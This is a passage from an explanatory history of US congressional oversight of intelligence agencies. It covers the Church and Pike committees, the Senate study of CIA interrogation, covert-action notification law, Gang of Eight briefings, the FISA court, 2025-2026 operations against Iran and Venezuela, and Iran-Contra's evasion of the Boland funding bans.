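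The FBI went further in 1967. As part of COINTELPRO, it forged a letter from a secret committee of the Ku Klux Klan, dismissing one Klan leader and suspending another, Robert Shelton. Shelton complained to the FBI that someone had committed mail fraud. The FBI told him that this was outside its jurisdiction, then asked postal inspectors what they intended to do. The inspectors had passed the complaint to the Justice Department, which decided not to investigate. The FBI never told the inspectors or the department that its own agents had written the letter. Once the risk of an investigation had passed, FBI headquarters ordered a second forgery, but the local office never sent it.

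Long's subcommittee had worried the CIA, but when the senator turned to electronic surveillance, FBI officials persuaded him that their practices needed no further investigation. They drafted a press release for him saying that his subcommittee had done "exhaustive research" and was satisfied with the FBI. The research seems to have consisted of a ninety-minute briefing by the FBI. Long did more harm by putting his name to the statement than if he had never looked, because it assured the public that someone had checked.

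However, the committee put the most blame on the senior officials above the agencies, because many had known enough to ask questions and had kept silent or approved. In terms of the four questions, some overseers did not know, but others knew and did not act. Attorney General Francis Biddle did act when he ordered J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, in 1943 to abolish a list of people to detain in an emergency. Hoover renamed the list and told his staff not to mention it outside the FBI, except to military intelligence.

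### Which reforms followed

Most of these programmes had ended before they were exposed. The FBI closed COINTELPRO in 1971, and the mail opening, CHAOS and the watch lists ended in 1973. The exception was SHAMROCK, which the defence secretary shut down in May 1975, the month the committee found its first clue. An NSA official told Snider that the shutdown was not really connected to the investigation and that the programme was producing little of value. But it had run for thirty years, so the timing suggests that the investigation may have played a part.

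The committee mainly influenced the rules that came afterwards. It deserves the most credit for the permanent Senate committee, and a good deal for the FISA court. Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, three months after the committee reported on CIA plots against foreign leaders. The Levin Center also credits the committee with the ten-year limit on the FBI director's term, but the Senate had already passed a bill to set one in 1974, before the committee existed.

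The committee failed to get the reform it considered most basic, a charter for each main agency that set out in law what the agency could and could not do. At the time the NSA had no such statute, only secret executive directives. Congress considered a comprehensive bill in 1978 and a shorter one in 1980, but enacted only a requirement to keep the two intelligence committees informed. It also never passed a proposed charter for the FBI. Instead, the Justice Department restricted domestic investigations through its own guidelines, which later attorneys general had the power to loosen and did loosen. The assassination ban has a similar weakness, because the committee had asked for a criminal statute but the ban is an executive order, which a president can revoke.

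The Church Committee warned that exposing past abuses would not prevent new ones without clear legal standards and effective oversight.

### Did it weaken American intelligence?

Critics have faulted the committee since 1975, and many did so again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some say it revealed secrets and frightened off people who might have helped. Snider had shared this fear and had urged his superiors not to name the telegraph companies. After the disclosure, a House subcommittee berated the companies' executives, and a group of people sued the companies. But Snider later concluded that companies had kept working with the agencies, with more lawyers and written agreements. He also thought the inquiry had been good for the NSA, because the agency adopted strict rules to avoid another one. Snider was judging his own past work, though by then he was also the CIA's inspector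 general and had seen the results from inside. He wrote in 1999, two years before the NSA again began to collect Americans' communications without court orders.

Little of the FBI surveillance that the Church Committee examined had helped keep the country safe, which counts against the claim that the FBI lost surveillance that protected the country. The FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, counting separate leads, but nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the main laws used to justify them. Congress's auditors looked at the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 and estimated that 1.3 percent led to a conviction. In about 2 percent, the FBI learned of some activity in advance, most often a speech, meeting or demonstration. The FBI objected that the auditors had concentrated on individuals and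 neglected groups.

Some of the FBI's work did prevent violence. Informants warned the FBI of a planned ambush of police officers and of a plot to dynamite two city blocks, and a check of its files helped stop an assassination attempt on a visiting head of state. The committee proposed to keep investigations like these and drop the rest. The rules may still have made the FBI miss some early warnings, since agents cannot always tell which group will turn violent.

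The charge is harder to test in the case of spying abroad. The CIA may have become more cautious, but it had also cut its staff deeply in 1973, before the committee existed, so its later weaknesses have more than one possible cause.

### The Pike Committee

The House voted 286 to 120 in February 1975 to create its own investigating committee, as the History News Network recounts, and put Nedzi in charge. Other members revolted when they learned that he had known about the CIA's file of abuses for more than a year, and the inquiry stopped before it had properly begun. The House started again in July under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, who had about half the time Church had.

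Pike was more combative than Church about documents, rejecting the CIA's conditions and relying on subpoenas. Lawyers at the White House and the CIA concluded that a court would probably enforce the subpoenas, and that a ruling against the president would set a bad precedent. They advised Ford to hand over the information and later ask Congress to suppress the report, according to Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes*.

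In September 1975 the Pike Committee published some classified words over the CIA's objection, and President Ford cut off its supply of secret documents. To regain access, the committee agreed that the president would have the final say on releasing such material. Pike argued that the agreement did not cover the committee's final report, but on 29 January 1976 the House disagreed, voting 246 to 124 to bar publication until the president had cleared the text.

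By then much of the report had leaked. The CBS reporter Daniel Schorr obtained a copy and passed it to *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 2*, a history of the NSA, the newspaper printed the entire report, but the History News Network says the public has never seen all of it.

Pike's findings deserved more attention. His committee asked what the agencies cost and whether they had predicted wars and coups, which the Church Committee's public reports covered in less depth. It also concluded that the CIA had generally done what presidents told it to do, whereas Church had once compared the agency to a rogue elephant. If Pike was right, tighter White House control would not have prevented much. The Pike Committee recommended a permanent House committee, published budget totals, full powers for Congress's auditors and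 an inspector general for intelligence. Members could easily ignore these recommendations because the House had voted to suppress the report. The House set up the permanent committee the next year, but the other changes took decades or came only in part.

### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

In 2009 the permanent Senate committee, by then more than thirty years old, had to reconstruct a CIA programme that had run while the committee was overseeing the agency. After the 2001 attacks the CIA had held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and keeping prisoners awake for days. In late 2007 the press reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. Committee staff then read the written records of those sessions and found that the interrogations had been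 much harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

The CIA would not send its records to the Senate, so the committee agreed to read them in a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network the agency had set up. CIA contractors reviewed each document before the staff could see it. The staff eventually received more than six million pages, including internal messages written at the time, far more raw material than the Church Committee had. But the agency held back some 9,400 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, and never handed them over. The CIA also removed hundreds of documents from the system after the staff had received them, and staff members noticed in 2010 that they were missing.

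The Senate committee's Republicans withdrew from the study in 2009, after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the CIA's interrogations. CIA officers were unlikely to talk to the Senate while they might face charges, so the Democratic staff worked from documents alone. The committee approved the full study of about 6,700 pages in December 2012, by 9 votes to 6, and published a summary of roughly 500 pages two years later.

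According to the summary, the CIA held at least 119 people, of whom at least 26 did not meet its own standard for detention. The committee checked the twenty examples of success that the CIA had cited most often against the records and concluded that all twenty were wrong in some fundamental respect. In some, the crucial information had come from another source or before the harsh treatment began.

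The committee also found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, to Congress, and to the Justice Department lawyers who had approved the techniques. An appendix compared CIA director Michael Hayden's 2007 testimony to the committee with the agency's own records and listed dozens of errors in it. Most members had first heard about the techniques from the CIA in September 2006, on the day President Bush made the programme public. Until then the CIA had briefed only the committee's leaders.

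In its 2013 response, the CIA conceded that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had managed them badly and had failed to hold officers accountable. It accepted that some of its statements had been wrong, but denied deliberately trying to mislead. It said that prisoners had given valuable information after harsh treatment, and that nobody could know whether they would have given it otherwise. This was a weaker claim than the agency had made to policymakers when it told them the techniques were necessary.

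Six Republican members wrote a long dissent, complaining that the staff had interviewed nobody and arguing that the programme had helped to capture terrorists and disrupt plots. The lack of interviews is the better criticism. The staff had transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and others, but had not chosen the questions. The criminal inquiry had also closed in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study, so the staff had some time to approach witnesses. But the findings about inaccurate statements rest mostly on messages that officers wrote at the time, which interviews could not have changed.

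### The search of the committee's computers

While working in the CIA's building, the committee's staff found draft summaries that the agency had written for its director, Leon Panetta. The drafts matched the Senate study on some points that the CIA later disputed in its official response. The staff took a partial copy back to the Senate.

In January 2014, CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the Senate to learn how the staff had obtained the drafts. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In a Senate speech that March, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA of violating the separation of powers. John Brennan, the CIA director, publicly denied that his agency had hacked into the Senate's computers.

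The CIA's inspector general investigated and largely supported Feinstein. He reported in July that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the Senate's side of the network or caused others to do so. They had searched staff emails and read some of them. He found no factual basis for the criminal complaint against the Senate staff, and said the three specialists had lacked candour when he questioned them. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side.

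Brennan then appointed an accountability board to consider discipline. Former senator Evan Bayh chaired it, and three of its five members were CIA officers. In January 2015 it cleared all five employees. The board reasoned that the CIA and the Senate had never signed a clear agreement about the network, so the employees could reasonably have thought they were protecting the agency's own system. This argument has some merit because the rules were vague. But Congress had no representative on the board, and Brennan, who had ordered an inquiry into the staff's conduct, had chosen its members.

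President Obama had banned the techniques in January 2009, before the study began. In 2015 Congress made the ban harder to reverse by passing a law that limits all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual. The Senate approved the limit by 78 votes to 21, a much wider margin than the committee's vote on its study. No CIA officer faced charges for the conduct described in the study.

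### Who held the documents and who could publish

| Inquiry | Control of documents | Control of publication | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee | Agencies selected and supplied them | The committee, which negotiated deletions and overrode the president on SHAMROCK | Fourteen reports, with three chapters removed |
| Pike Committee | Agencies gave way to subpoenas | The full House, which deferred to the president | Recommendations, and a leaked text |
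| Interrogation study | The CIA, on its own premises and network | The committee voted to release, but the executive branch declassified the text | A summary, less than a tenth of the study |

None of the three inquiries fully controlled both its access to documents and the publication of its findings. Pike's experience suggests that good access is of limited use to a committee that cannot publish, since the administration could surrender documents with little risk once it expected to suppress the conclusions. The Church Committee had poorer access, but its threat to publish was credible. To block publication, its opponents had to persuade a majority of eleven senators, while Pike needed a majority of the whole House to publish.

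The interrogation study had the richest evidence, but it depended on the CIA, which could remove documents and look through the investigators' work when it suspected them. The committee could have bypassed the declassification process under a 1976 Senate rule that allows the full Senate to release secret material over a president's objection. It never used the rule and instead spent eight months arguing with the executive branch over what to black out, and the full study stayed classified.

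These comparisons involve only three cases, and party politics also differed between them. Church worked hard to keep Republicans on his committee involved, even when fellow Democrats complained, though three of the Republicans still wrote separately from the majority in the final report. Republicans withdrew from the interrogation study within months. When their party took control of the Senate in 2015, the intelligence committee's new chairman asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study.

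## Informing Congress in secret

The CIA kept its harsh interrogations from most of the Senate Intelligence Committee until 2006, although the law required it to keep the committee informed. Congress has rewritten that requirement several times since 1974, usually after someone evaded it. The president still decides how many members are told about a secret operation and has some control over when, and those members can seldom use what they learn.

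### The president's signature

Before 1974 a president could approve a secret operation without signing anything, then deny all knowledge if it went wrong. In September 1974 newspapers reported that the CIA had spent millions of dollars undermining the elected government of Chile. Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment three months later. It required the president to take responsibility for secret operations by making a finding, and required that they be reported to Congress "in a timely fashion".

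The reports had to be "timely", but they did not have to come before an operation began. They also went to as many as eight committees, and the agencies complained that so many people could not keep a secret. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 reduced the number of committees receiving reports from eight to two. In return, the agencies had to keep those two fully informed, even about significant operations that had not yet begun.

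President Carter would not accept this as an absolute rule. That April he had sent soldiers to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. The act allowed two exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). For especially sensitive covert actions, presidents could limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. Presidents could also give no advance notice at all, provided they informed the committees "in a timely fashion" and explained the delay.

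### The mines in Nicaragua's harbours

In early 1984 the CIA was backing the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the Senate was debating whether to give them another $21 million. During the debate a member of the Intelligence Committee said that President Reagan had approved the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Barry Goldwater, by then the committee's chairman, denied it because he had never heard of it, but he found out the next day that it was true.

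Goldwater had once argued that the less Congress knew about the CIA, the better. Now he wrote to William Casey, the CIA director, that mining was an act of war and that "this is no way to run a railroad". He complained that he had been forced to apologise to the members of his committee, while his counterpart in the House had known all along.

The CIA replied that it had discussed the mining eleven times in congressional briefings that year. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the committee had heard a single sentence about it in a meeting of more than two hours. That sentence mentioned mines in three harbours but left out who had laid them.

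Another Democrat on the committee, Patrick Leahy, said in a television interview, which the CIA filed as *Nicaragua (Mining)*, that he felt he had been adequately informed, though he voted to condemn the mining anyway. Two members with the same right to information thus disagreed about whether the CIA had told them. An agency can technically meet its duty to inform with a sentence that only an alert member will follow up.

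The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. The House followed by 281 to 111, according to NZPA-Reuter's *House urges end to mining*. Neither resolution was binding, and Reagan said he could live with that. The more lasting complaint came from an unnamed Democrat on the Senate committee, in the press report *Latin Debate Refocused*. The senator said that mining a harbour came close to an act of war, but that Congress had skipped its normal debate because the mining was part of a covert operation.

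Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman. Casey then conceded that he should have told the committee more clearly (Agronsky & Company, *Casey/Nicaragua*, television programme, 1984), and Moynihan stayed. In June Casey and the committee's leaders signed the Casey Accords, an informal agreement on how the CIA would report covert action. In 1986 they added a promise from Casey to give advance notice whenever an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. Reagan had reportedly authorised the sale of missiles to Iran in secret several months earlier (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and Casey knew about the missiles but had not told the committee.

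### What the 1991 Act repaired

The missile sales, which became half of the Iran-Contra affair, showed how loosely a president could interpret the requirement for "timely" notice. Reagan signed one finding after the shipment it was supposed to authorise. In January 1986 he signed another, which ordered Casey not to tell Congress, and Congress learned of the sales from the press ten months later. When the affair came out, Justice Department lawyers argued that the law gave a president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report.

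Congress passed a stricter bill in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, his main objection was to a sentence that defined covert action to include asking a foreign government or a private citizen to carry out a covert action for the United States. The request alone would have needed a finding. Bush thought this was too vague and would interfere with diplomacy. Congress dropped the sentence, and he signed a new version of the bill in August 1991.

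That act still governs covert action by every agency, not only the CIA. CIA officers usually draft a finding, White House lawyers and senior officials review it, and the president signs it. The operation must be important to national security and support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" (govinfo). In an emergency, the president may decide before writing the finding, but must put the decision in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a violation of the Constitution or any statute. It must also name the agencies involved and, under the compromise with Bush, disclose whether outsiders will take part.

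The president must send the finding to the committees as soon as possible after signing it and before the operation starts. But Congress kept the exception that lets a president start an operation without advance notice, provided he informs the committees "in a timely fashion." Bush maintained that the Constitution let him withhold notice for longer than a few days if he had to. Congress disagreed, and no court has settled the matter.

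The committees have no vote on a finding, but they can ask for more information, including the legal basis. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* lists some ways they can press an objection, including targeting the CIA's budget, holding up nominations to its top posts, and alerting the appropriators or even their full chambers. All of these require votes or allies, and a member seeking allies must first find colleagues who are allowed to hear about the operation.

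### Briefings for eight

Members of Congress find it hardest to gain allies after a Gang of Eight briefing. By custom, the eight members come without staff, take no notes, and may not discuss what they hear with other members of the intelligence committees. They cannot ask an engineer whether a system would work as described or a lawyer whether it is legal. Senator Rockefeller attended one such briefing, on the warrantless wiretapping programme, in 2003. He then wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand because he could not give the letter to a typist. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he felt unable to evaluate what he had heard, let alone endorse it.

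Without notes, members also cannot prove later what an agency told them. In 2009 the CIA released a list of the briefings it had given on interrogation. Bob Graham, the former Senate committee chairman, was unusual in keeping daily notebooks, which showed no briefing on three of the four dates the agency had given him. The CIA conceded that he was right.

The law lets the president choose a smaller audience, but only in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The executive branch added the other restrictions, and congressional leaders went along with them. The executive branch has also used these small briefings for programmes that may not have qualified. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence under President Obama, told the Senate that neither the wiretapping nor the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners had been covert action,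 so neither should have gone only to the eight. Secrecy News noted that Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, had described the interrogation programme differently. If Blair and Hayden could not agree on which rule applied, the members being briefed were unlikely to know.

In 2010 the House tried to replace the Gang of Eight with procedures that the committees would write. It gave way to the Senate, which preferred smaller changes. The president must now give written reasons for limiting a briefing, and reconsider after 180 days. The other committee members also receive a general description of the finding, so they at least know that information is being withheld and can object.

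### James Clapper's answer

On 12 March 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee held a public hearing with James Clapper, Blair's successor as director of national intelligence. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir." Wyden asked again, and Clapper answered, "Not wittingly."

The NSA was in fact collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Wyden knew this from classified briefings, and his colleagues on the committee had access to the same information. He had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance, and his staff asked for a correction afterwards. Clapper's staff privately acknowledged the error to them, but Clapper did not correct his public answer. For almost three months, no senator told the public that the answer was false. Then Edward Snowden, an NSA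 contractor, leaked a court order for the records.

Clapper gave more than one explanation for his answer. In a television interview that June, he said he had replied in the "least untruthful" way he could, and compared the question to asking a man when he will stop beating his wife. He also said that to him, "collecting" someone's data meant reading it, like taking a book off a library shelf to read. Later that month he apologised to the committee's chairwoman for an answer he called clearly erroneous. He wrote that he had been thinking of a different programme, which collects the content of foreigners' messages, and had not thought of the telephone records.

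These explanations are hard to reconcile, because Clapper could not have chosen the least untruthful answer without knowing which programme the question was about. His defenders fairly point out that the programme's existence was classified, and that many listeners would have taken a public refusal to answer as a yes. But officials often offer to answer in closed session, and he could have sent the committee a classified correction in March. No prosecutor charged him.

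Wyden had no good way to object. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can punish its own members. Under the resolution that created the Intelligence Committee, a senator who discloses its secrets risks censure, removal from the committee or expulsion from the Senate. To publish lawfully, a senator has to win a committee vote, and possibly one in the full Senate.

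Representative Robert Torricelli publicly revealed in 1995 that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll. The House ethics committee investigated him and decided not to punish him because the rule was unclear, an outcome no member could have counted on beforehand.

So Wyden drops hints instead. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, without revealing the interpretation. On 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, he read out a letter from fellow senators who expected the government to publish a secret FISA court ruling on Section 702 within 15 days, but it did not. In June, Wyden (2026) asked colleagues to go to the Senate's secure reading room, where he had left a classified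 letter describing the ruling. This let senators, but not voters, learn what worried him.

### A seat in the FISA court

In April 2024, a law renewing Section 702 entitled some members of Congress to attend "any proceeding" of the FISA court and of the court that hears its appeals, giving them a source of information that does not depend on agency briefings. The right covers the Gang of Eight, the leaders of the two Judiciary committees and staff they designate, about two dozen people, according to The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*.

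In November 2024, the Justice Department wrote rules for these visits that withdrew much of what Congress had granted. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter to the attorney general. The department claimed the power to remove members from any part of a hearing. It would admit only four congressional observers at a time and barred staff from attending alongside the member they worked for. Observers could not take notes or ask participants for documents, and they could discuss what they saw only with others on the list. In effect, the department applied the customs of a Gang of Eight briefing to court hearings that Congress was attending partly to check the department's own conduct.

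A former official defended the department's tight control, telling The Record that visits created "tremendous potential" for accidental leaks. Grassley and Durbin replied that everyone allowed in already had clearance, and that congressional staff routinely keep classified notebooks in secure storage.

In 2026 Grassley got most of what he wanted. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls for Clean FISA Extension after Securing Key Transparency Reforms*, the Justice Department agreed to drop the power of removal and the bans on notes, document requests and sharing with other cleared people, and to look for overflow space when the courtroom was full. Grassley then backed an 18-month extension of Section 702 without further changes. In his press release he blamed the Biden administration for the restrictions, though he and Durbin had criticised both administrations in their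 letter for keeping them. Some House members wanted a legal requirement rather than a promise. A draft bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in April would have ordered the attorney general to revoke the old procedures within 60 days.

The visits may not reveal much. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told The Record that the government usually shows the court a draft first and fixes whatever seems likely to trouble the judge, so visitors arrive after much of the argument is over. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance, expected few members to find time to attend. She thought another part of the 2024 law was more valuable, which requires the government to send transcripts to the committees. She is probably right, since many more members can read a transcript, and they don't have to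 rely on anyone's memory.

### Notice in 2025 and 2026

What a president must tell Congress about an operation depends on the legal category he chooses for it, as recent operations against Iran and Venezuela show. Covert action falls under the 1991 Act, and open military action under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop after 60 days unless Congress authorises him to continue. It does not mention the Gang of Eight. Presidents have generally briefed those eight members before sensitive military strikes as well, but PolitiFact describes this as a precedent, not a legal duty.

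| Operation | Governing law | Who in Congress heard beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | War powers | Not the full Gang of Eight; accounts differ on whether Republicans did |
| CIA drone strike on a Venezuelan dock, December 2025 | Intelligence law | Not publicly known; the law required a finding and notice |
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | War powers, according to critics; the administration called it law enforcement | Nobody |
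| US-Israeli strikes on Iran, February 2026 | War powers | Seven of the Gang of Eight |

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025) reported that President Trump publicly confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorised CIA covert action there, even though covert action is by definition meant to hide the government's role. In December the CIA struck a dock that drug traffickers were believed to use. The Associated Press, in Michigan Public's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025), suggested that Trump might have given the job to the CIA because lawmakers would scrutinise it less than a military strike. No official confirmed that motive, but the incentive exists, because a CIA strike leads to a secret briefing, while a military strike leads to a report that members can argue about in public and perhaps a vote. The unnamed senator had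 made the same complaint about the mines in 1984.

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that advance notice would have endangered the mission, and Trump told reporters that "Congress has a tendency to leak", according to Michigan Public (2026). Scripps News reported that the administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military help, because Maduro was under indictment in the United States. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the lack of advance notice. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer presses Republicans critical of Venezuela attack* quotes him as saying that the FBI does not notify Congress before it arrests a drug trafficker. The comparison is weak, because the FBI does not need an invasion force to make an arrest. But the executive branch has little reason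 to provide advance notice if the chairman of an oversight committee does not want it.

The administration gave more notice before it attacked Iran on 28 February. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour that Tuesday, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and phoned them on Friday night. He reached seven of the eight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). The armed services committees learned of the strikes only after they had begun. Trump then sent Congress the report that the War Powers Resolution requires. As the 60-day limit approached, he wrote to the House speaker that hostilities had ended with the ceasefire in April. Democrats answered that the United States was still blockading Iran by sea, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

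Even when war-powers law governed an operation, intelligence law still required the agencies to keep the two committees informed about what they knew. The agencies also lapsed in this duty. Reuters reported in November 2026, in The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, that members and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the director of national intelligence's office after the strikes of June 2025, and again after Maduro's capture.

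### Do members of Congress leak?

The director's staff had accused lawmakers of leaking. The risk of leaks has been the executive branch's main argument for narrow briefings since the 1970s. A premature leak can get soldiers or informants killed, and a single member who opposes an operation could in effect veto it by telling a reporter, although Congress never enacted such a veto.

The dispute of June 2025 shows how thin the evidence for blaming Congress for a leak can be. The administration put a preliminary assessment of the damage in Iran on the system it uses to share intelligence with Congress late on a Monday, and news organisations had published details by Tuesday afternoon. Officials believed the posting had led to the leak, according to Axios' *Democrats rage as Trump limits classified intel sharing with Congress* (2025), and the White House restricted what it shared. House Speaker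 Mike Johnson blamed Democrats in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, condemned the leak but called the accusation unsubstantiated speculation. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not identify the leaker, because people in the executive branch also had the assessment.

Some people in Congress have leaked. Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after he let a reporter see an unclassified draft report on Iran-Contra. In 2018 the committee's former security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. But the largest known leaks of the past two decades, including Snowden's, came from people who worked for the executive branch or its contractors. In March 2025 senior officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat to which they had accidentally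 added a journalist. By contrast, leaders of the intelligence committees knew for months about the compound in Pakistan where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding, and it stayed secret until the raid in 2011.

A list of known cases cannot settle the question, because most leakers are never caught and far more people in the executive branch hold secrets in the first place. The useful comparison is how much risk each extra briefing adds. Suppose that 500 officials and soldiers know about an operation and that each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

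1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39.4%.

Telling the Gang of Eight raises the chance of a leak to about 39.8 percent, compared with about 45 percent for telling a hundred members and staff of the two committees. These figures are invented, and a legislator who opposes an operation may be more likely to leak than a pilot about to fly it. But even if each of the eight were ten times as likely to leak as anyone else, the chance would rise only to about 44 percent. The risk of leaks is a reason of some force against briefing both committees in full a few hours before a raid. It is a poor reason for telling nobody, and it does not justify denying a lawyer to eight people who already know the secret.

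## Refusing money and letting powers expire

Congress can refuse to fund a covert action, though it cannot veto one, because the Constitution bars taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress can also give a surveillance power a sunset, a date on which the power lapses unless both chambers vote to renew it. These are Congress's strongest tools because neither depends on persuading the agency. In the 1980s, however, White House staff evaded a spending ban by finding money elsewhere, and in 2026 surveillance continued after the law authorizing it had lapsed.

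### How Congress pays for secrets

The intelligence committees' annual authorisation act limits programme spending, but its public text contains few figures because the amounts are in a classified schedule. The appropriators then put most of the money in the defence budget under vague headings, and other departments can transfer funds to the CIA.

For decades the government kept even its total spending on intelligence secret. The Constitution requires a public account of all federal spending, but in 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to sue for an account of the CIA's. Since 2007 the law has required officials to publish the total for the main national programme after each financial year. For 2024 it was $76.5 billion, with another $29.8 billion for military intelligence. Each agency's share is still classified.

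A 1985 law lets agencies spend money on intelligence only if Congress has "specifically authorized" the activity. Appropriators routinely get around this requirement, and the veto it seems to give the intelligence committees, by adding a sentence to the defence bill that deems the money authorised until an authorisation act passes. No authorisation act became law between December 2004 and October 2010, and the agencies went on spending. President George W. Bush vetoed one in 2008 because it would have limited CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual, and the CIA lost no funding as a result.

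Refusing money worked in Angola, where the CIA was arming factions in a civil war. The Senate voted 54 to 22 in December 1975 to cut off funds, and the House agreed the next month. President Ford signed the ban, though he disliked it, and the CIA wound the operation down.

### The Boland amendments

President Reagan was much less willing to abandon the Contras. Congress restricted help to them through a series of Boland Amendments, named after Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The House passed the first by 411 to 0.

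| Date | What Congress allowed |
|---|---|
| December 1982 | No CIA or Defense Department money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" |
| December 1983 | Up to $24 million |
| October 1984 | No support for military operations, direct or indirect |
| August 1985 | $27 million for non-military supplies |
| October 1986 | $100 million, including weapons |

The first version of the ban depended on the administration's purpose in spending the money, which made it easy to satisfy. The administration said it was paying the Contras only to stop Nicaragua from sending arms to rebels in El Salvador. The Contras themselves wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, but the ban did not mention their purpose.

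After the mining of the harbours, Congress wrote the 1984 version to close that gap. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from spending money that would have the effect of supporting the Contras' military operations, whatever its purpose.

### How the White House got round the ban

Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras together "body and soul". McFarlane gave the work to Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy. The ban did not name the council. In 1985, a lawyer for the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House watchdog that was supposed to report illegal activity to the president, concluded that the ban did not apply to the council's staff. His research included a brief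 conversation with North, who denied helping the Contras militarily.

North and his colleagues then raised money that Congress did not control. According to the joint congressional committees that investigated the affair in 1987, Saudi Arabia gave $32 million and Taiwan $2 million. Private American donors also contributed. The retired general Richard Secord and his business partner Albert Hakim ran a network of companies, which they called the Enterprise, with its own aircraft, ship and Swiss bank accounts. The Enterprise also handled missile sales to Iran, charging the Iranians much more than it paid the US government. The committees traced about $16 million in profit from these sales and found that at least $3.8 million of it went to the Contras.

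Each half of the affair helped keep the other secret. Because Reagan had ordered the CIA director not to tell Congress about the missile sales, the intelligence committees had no reason to ask where the profits went.

Members of Congress asked about North after newspapers reported in 1985 that he was helping the Contras. McFarlane wrote back that nobody on his staff had broken the letter or the spirit of the law. In August 1986 members of the House Intelligence Committee questioned North in person, and he denied raising money or giving military advice. The members had no source of information except the people they suspected, and the committee let the matter drop. John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane, sent North a message saying "Well done". North later admitted under oath that he had misled the members.

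The affair came out by accident. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. A month later a Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales. Justice Department lawyers searched North's office and found a memo about sending the profits to the Contras. North had been shredding papers, but the White House computer system had kept copies of messages that he and Poindexter thought they had deleted.

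An independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, charged fourteen people, and eleven pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Most cases concerned lying to Congress or obstructing its inquiries. None was for violating the Boland amendment, which carried no criminal penalty. Appeals courts threw out the convictions of North and Poindexter because Congress had given both men immunity in exchange for testimony, and that testimony might have influenced their trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in December 1992. Only one defendant, a former CIA officer convicted of tax offences, went to prison.

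### The case for the president

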